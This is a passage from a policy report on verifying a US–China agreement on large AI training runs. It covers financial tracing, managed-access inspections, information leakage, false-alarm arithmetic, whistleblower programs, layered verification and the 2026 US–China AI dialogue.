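| Bank secrecy | Investigators may not know which bank to ask | They can ask the developer first, then seek help from foreign authorities |

State funding is the most serious obstacle to using financial records to verify an international agreement. Chinese and American banks send reports of suspicious payments to their own governments, and a government that runs a secret project won't pass on reports about itself. A rival government might learn more from foreign suppliers if the project has to import equipment. Rahman is optimistic about financial detection only when the buyers are private.

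Cloud credits are a problem even when no one is trying to hide them, because the transfer takes place in the cloud company's own ledger. A government could likewise offer a data center free land and electricity in return for part of its computing capacity. A monitor would have to read the contract to learn about either arrangement.

False alarms could overwhelm a system that searches for unknown sites. Suppose companies place 100,000 large orders a year for transformers, generators and cooling equipment, and ten of these are for hidden AI data centers. A system that flags nine of the ten, and 1% of all the others, would produce about 1,009 reports, of which only nine (less than 1%) would be correct. Investigators could require a second sign before acting, such as a purchase of AI servers by a company with the same owner. That would save them much work, but they would miss any site whose operator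 made the purchases through unconnected companies.

When the developer is known, the monitor mainly needs the legal right to see documents. It could ask for the shareholder register, loan agreements and cloud contracts, then trace the beneficial owner of each company listed in them. For Meta's Hyperion data center, the bond issuer's records should lead to lenders not listed in Meta's accounts. Some of the owners and lenders found this way would be investment funds whose own investors are confidential, and the monitor would have to repeat the request abroad.

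## Inspecting suspected sites under a US–China agreement

A suspicious payment, a satellite image or a gap in a chip registry may lead investigators to a building, but inspectors still have to visit it. Rival states would first have to agree on who may demand a visit, what inspectors may see and what happens if they find something. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines such an agreement between the United States and China to look for likely points of failure. He describes his test case as "deliberately demanding".

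MIRI's treaty and Plan A would limit what developers may train, while Daley's agreement would only require each country to warn the other. Under Daley's agreement, developers could train models of any size, but runs above a set amount of computing would have to be declared in advance and monitored until they ended. Daley thinks rivals might accept this if both expect to keep developing AI and neither believes a small lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to give warnings.

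### From declaration to managed access

Each country's laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two countries, would receive a narrowly defined part of these records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the comparison suggested a violation, the secretariat would request "managed access" to the site. In arms control, this means a visit during which the host may protect its secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still investigate the suspected violation.

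In a challenge inspection, as in MIRI's draft, the other state demands the visit. If a secretariat requests it instead, the request is less of an accusation, but another body then has to act before inspectors can visit a suspected site.

| Step | Who acts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a large run in advance | Each state, for its developers | The threshold is fixed by agreement |
| Keep records of chip use | Developers, cloud companies, cluster operators | National law sets the duty |
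| Compare records with inventories | Secretariat | Secretariat |
| Request access to a site | Secretariat | Daley does not say whether a government could refuse |
| Judge whether a breach occurred | Daley leaves this open | The parties define a significant breach beforehand |
| Respond to a breach | The two governments | The parties agree on consequences beforehand |

When North Korea refused inspectors access in 1993, the IAEA's board could report the country to the UN Security Council despite its objections. In a governing body made up of only the US and China, neither member could outvote the other, so either could block an inspection request unless the rules let the secretariat's staff act alone.

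In the running example, the lease alone would not hide the affiliate's 50,000 chips, because the cloud company would have to keep records too. If the inventory showed 150,000 chips and the records accounted for the work of only 100,000, the secretariat would ask about the other 50,000. But if the cloud company's data center were in Malaysia, it might be outside both parties' jurisdiction. Daley acknowledges that a real system would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips.

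The secretariat would also have to work fast. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, 50,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would cross it in

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

If the secretariat took a month to notice the gap and the governments argued about access for another month, inspectors would arrive too late. Daley says that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other country information but no warning. He wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to suspended market access.

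### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a tradeoff, which Daley applies to AI. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting side and is tolerable to the other.

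The problem is worst when outside monitoring isn't enough and permitted and prohibited work share a building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast biotechnology with missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to identify from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

AI data centers fall between these cases. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve paying customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who checked chip numbers, network connections and workloads could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Inspections could also reveal details of how a company trains its models.

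As with reports to a regulator, counting chips reveals less than examining models or algorithms would. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the risk of attack. Host officials also accompany nuclear inspectors throughout their visits. A government might therefore let inspectors count chips but refuse to let them read code.

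Daley addresses the tradeoff with a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country must be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise to ignore other information would not be enough. Cankaya's design attempts this kind of separation with an isolated cluster that releases only a verdict.

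Even a system that gives only yes-or-no answers can leak information. One answer to "Did this site do undeclared training today?" reveals very little, but a year of daily answers about whether the site did any training at all would reveal the company's training schedule. A rival could combine the answers with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, or store them until better AI can extract more. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that filterability would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

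Daley fears a feedback loop in which a country worried about spying restricts access, leaving its rival with more doubt. The rival's politicians then demand more intrusive checks, which makes the worry about spying worse. Better analysis can speed this up, because a tool that extracts more evidence of cheating from a record may also extract more secrets. This is a plausible account of how negotiations could fail, but Daley bases it on the history of other weapons and has no AI negotiation to test it on.

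### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit some suspected sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The talks did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

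More inspections would have raised the chance of catching a secret test, but seismologists could not determine how high that chance needed to be. According to Daley, each number of inspections was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. A government that considered one secret test a disaster would want many inspections. Another might accept a few because it thought that even a modest risk of exposure would deter cheating and that a test ban was worth having.

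Politicians can also use technical doubt to oppose an agreement they dislike for other reasons. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of the ban emphasized the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to build the cavity without leaving other evidence. The technical evidence did not determine how much risk to accept.

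Negotiators on AI would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. They would also have to decide how to count a run split among several companies, and when better algorithms had made the size threshold obsolete. Daley proposes testing the methods against threats chosen in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication, to make it harder to manufacture doubt. A panel of experts whom both sides trust could examine the sensitive results in private and publish only the conclusions and their uncertainty.

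*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), likewise argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also limited it. The essay warns against treating all nuclear verification as one model. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program really is civilian, while arms-control verification lets countries check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. Daley's secretariat would keep accounts much as the IAEA does, but his agreement would depend on a bargain between two rivals.

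### False alarms among 1,000 sites

The number of visits matters more when the evidence that prompts them is weak. Suppose the two countries have 1,000 large computing sites and one of them is breaking the agreement. A detector flags a violator 90% of the time and an honest site 2% of the time. On average, it produces

true flags = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false flags = 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20

That makes about 21 flags, of which about 4% (0.9 ÷ 20.9) are real. As in the search for suspicious equipment orders, nearly all the flags fall on honest cases.

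If the agreement allowed seven inspections a year, and inspectors chose among the 21 flagged sites at random, they would have about a 30% chance (0.9 × 7/21) of visiting the violator. With three inspections, the chance would fall to about 13%. Visiting all 21 sites would raise it to 90%, but also open about 20 honest sites to a rival's inspectors.

A second test would reduce false flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, both tests would flag about 1.2 sites on average, and two-thirds of those flags would be correct. But the chance of flagging the violator would fall from 90% to 81%. In practice the errors may well be related, because a site with unusual equipment could look suspicious in both tests.

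Because most flags are false, inspectors need options between ignoring one and accusing a government. Baker and colleagues suggest a sequence of steps:

1. Ask the other side for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission like those used in arms control.
2. Examine the suspicious site or organization more closely with the usual methods.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, with the inspected side's cooperation.
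4. Demand that some or all of its clusters shut down during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't gain by committing many small, ambiguous violations.

Shutting down a site with 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million in lost computing, at $2 an hour per chip. If all 21 flagged sites were that large, the total would be about $700 million. The governments would also need to work out who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations by others. A failure to report would then be evidence that they were involved, though it could also mean that they hadn't noticed the violation.

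### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a secret project can report things that no sensor outside the building would detect. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. An undeclared data center would also involve builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. Finance, procurement and legal staff would know about it too and might be able to tell inspectors who was paying for it, which inspectors could not learn from seeing the machines.

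If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 30 people know, the chance falls to 26%. A state could reduce it further by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

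A state might monitor its employees' phones and computers, so a website for anonymous reports would offer whistleblowers little protection. Baker and colleagues instead propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspecting side. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a longer visit would not identify a whistleblower. Large companies such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, could send only those in relevant jobs.

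During the visit, an employee could check the employer's declarations on a closely supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. A technician who had installed 5,000 servers in a hall would notice if the declaration listed 3,000, even without knowing what the other 2,000 were for. Rewards and asylum could encourage people to come forward. Rewards might also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation.

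Interviews can expose a violation even if nobody intends to reveal it, because inspectors can ask several people about the same work and look for contradictions. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications and share what they learned, as some did with the IAEA over Iraq and North Korea. A secretariat governed by both countries would have trouble using this evidence. An American agency might not want to show Chinese officials how it had obtained a document, and without that information the officials might suspect a forgery.

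### How the six layers combine

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers": whistleblower programs, interviews, national intelligence and three technical layers. Each is a set of related methods that can, at least in principle, check all four of the proposal's subgoals, including the absence of hidden clusters.

| Layer | Main evidence | How it deals with a hidden cluster | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
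| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Chips refuse to run prohibited work | Some features exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Inspectors track chips from factory to disposal | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Locked servers refuse prohibited work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
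| Whistleblower programs | Voluntary reports from staff | Builders, suppliers or engineers report it | Ready to introduce, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Inspectors question the same groups | Fairly simple, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Agencies look for the site and its staff | Already in use, with uncertain results |

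Chip tracking and locked servers could swap places in the table, because neither depends on taps or sensors to find a hidden cluster. The locks would make such a cluster useless for prohibited work even if nobody found it. One version of the lock would slow a chip down unless the chip regularly received a new license. But governments would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, mostly by other means.

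Several layers are useful because a state would have to defeat all of them. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a particular violation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one caught it would be

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", but a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence sources all at once. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one, and the chance that at least one layer succeeds would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If the technical layers also did not work at all, the chance would be 50%.

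One layer of verification can also expose attempts to evade another. Defeating a chip's security features or altering a sensor takes skilled people, who might disclose the work or give it away by mistake in an interview. A state that hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and its staff could report the project.

Baker and colleagues list inspections of suspected sites as a supplementary method rather than as one of their layers, because inspectors first need information from another source about where to go and because training may be spread over many small clusters. Under Daley's agreement, managed access is therefore only as useful as the evidence that leads to a request.

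### How soon inspections could begin

Baker and colleagues give no dates for when the technical layers would be ready. They say operators could add sensors and some taps to existing data centers. They want pilot projects, and then expert teams to try to defeat the equipment, before anyone manufactures it at scale. Funding was small when they wrote in 2025. They cite $4.1 million in 2024 grants, about the price of 140 H100s, for one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work.

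In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that physical inspections could begin at once, but they thought most other verification methods would need years of research. Their main exception was a secure processor that would sit next to an AI chip and monitor or restrict its work, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

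They also consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues are unsure. Neither judgment is based on a trial in the AI industry. The more cautious judgment seems better supported for an agreement between powerful states, and Rahman also gives whistleblowers a low rating against such states.

Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful that verification could work soon, because greater access can often substitute for missing technology. But the methods available soonest also let a rival's inspectors into the building, which brings back the tradeoff Coe and Vaynman describe. Better technology might reduce the intrusion, but governments would have to pay for years of work before knowing whether they would reach an agreement.

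Daley suggests that the United States and China start testing inspection methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. He recommends short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises.

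### The US–China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to something much more limited when they met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, inspections or computing power.

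InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the announced channel for AI incidents had no starting date and that the governments had not specified which incidents would trigger its use or what information they would share.

By November 11, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Sputnik did not say whether the exchange planned for November had taken place.

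Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to report incidents, not a broad agreement on governing AI. Paul Triolo, who specializes in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to tell each other about incidents, and probably need technical staff to run the system.

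Either government could also use such a channel to make its first requests for an explanation if it suspected an undeclared training run. But each government would still choose what to disclose, and nobody would check what it left out. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US–China relations could support.
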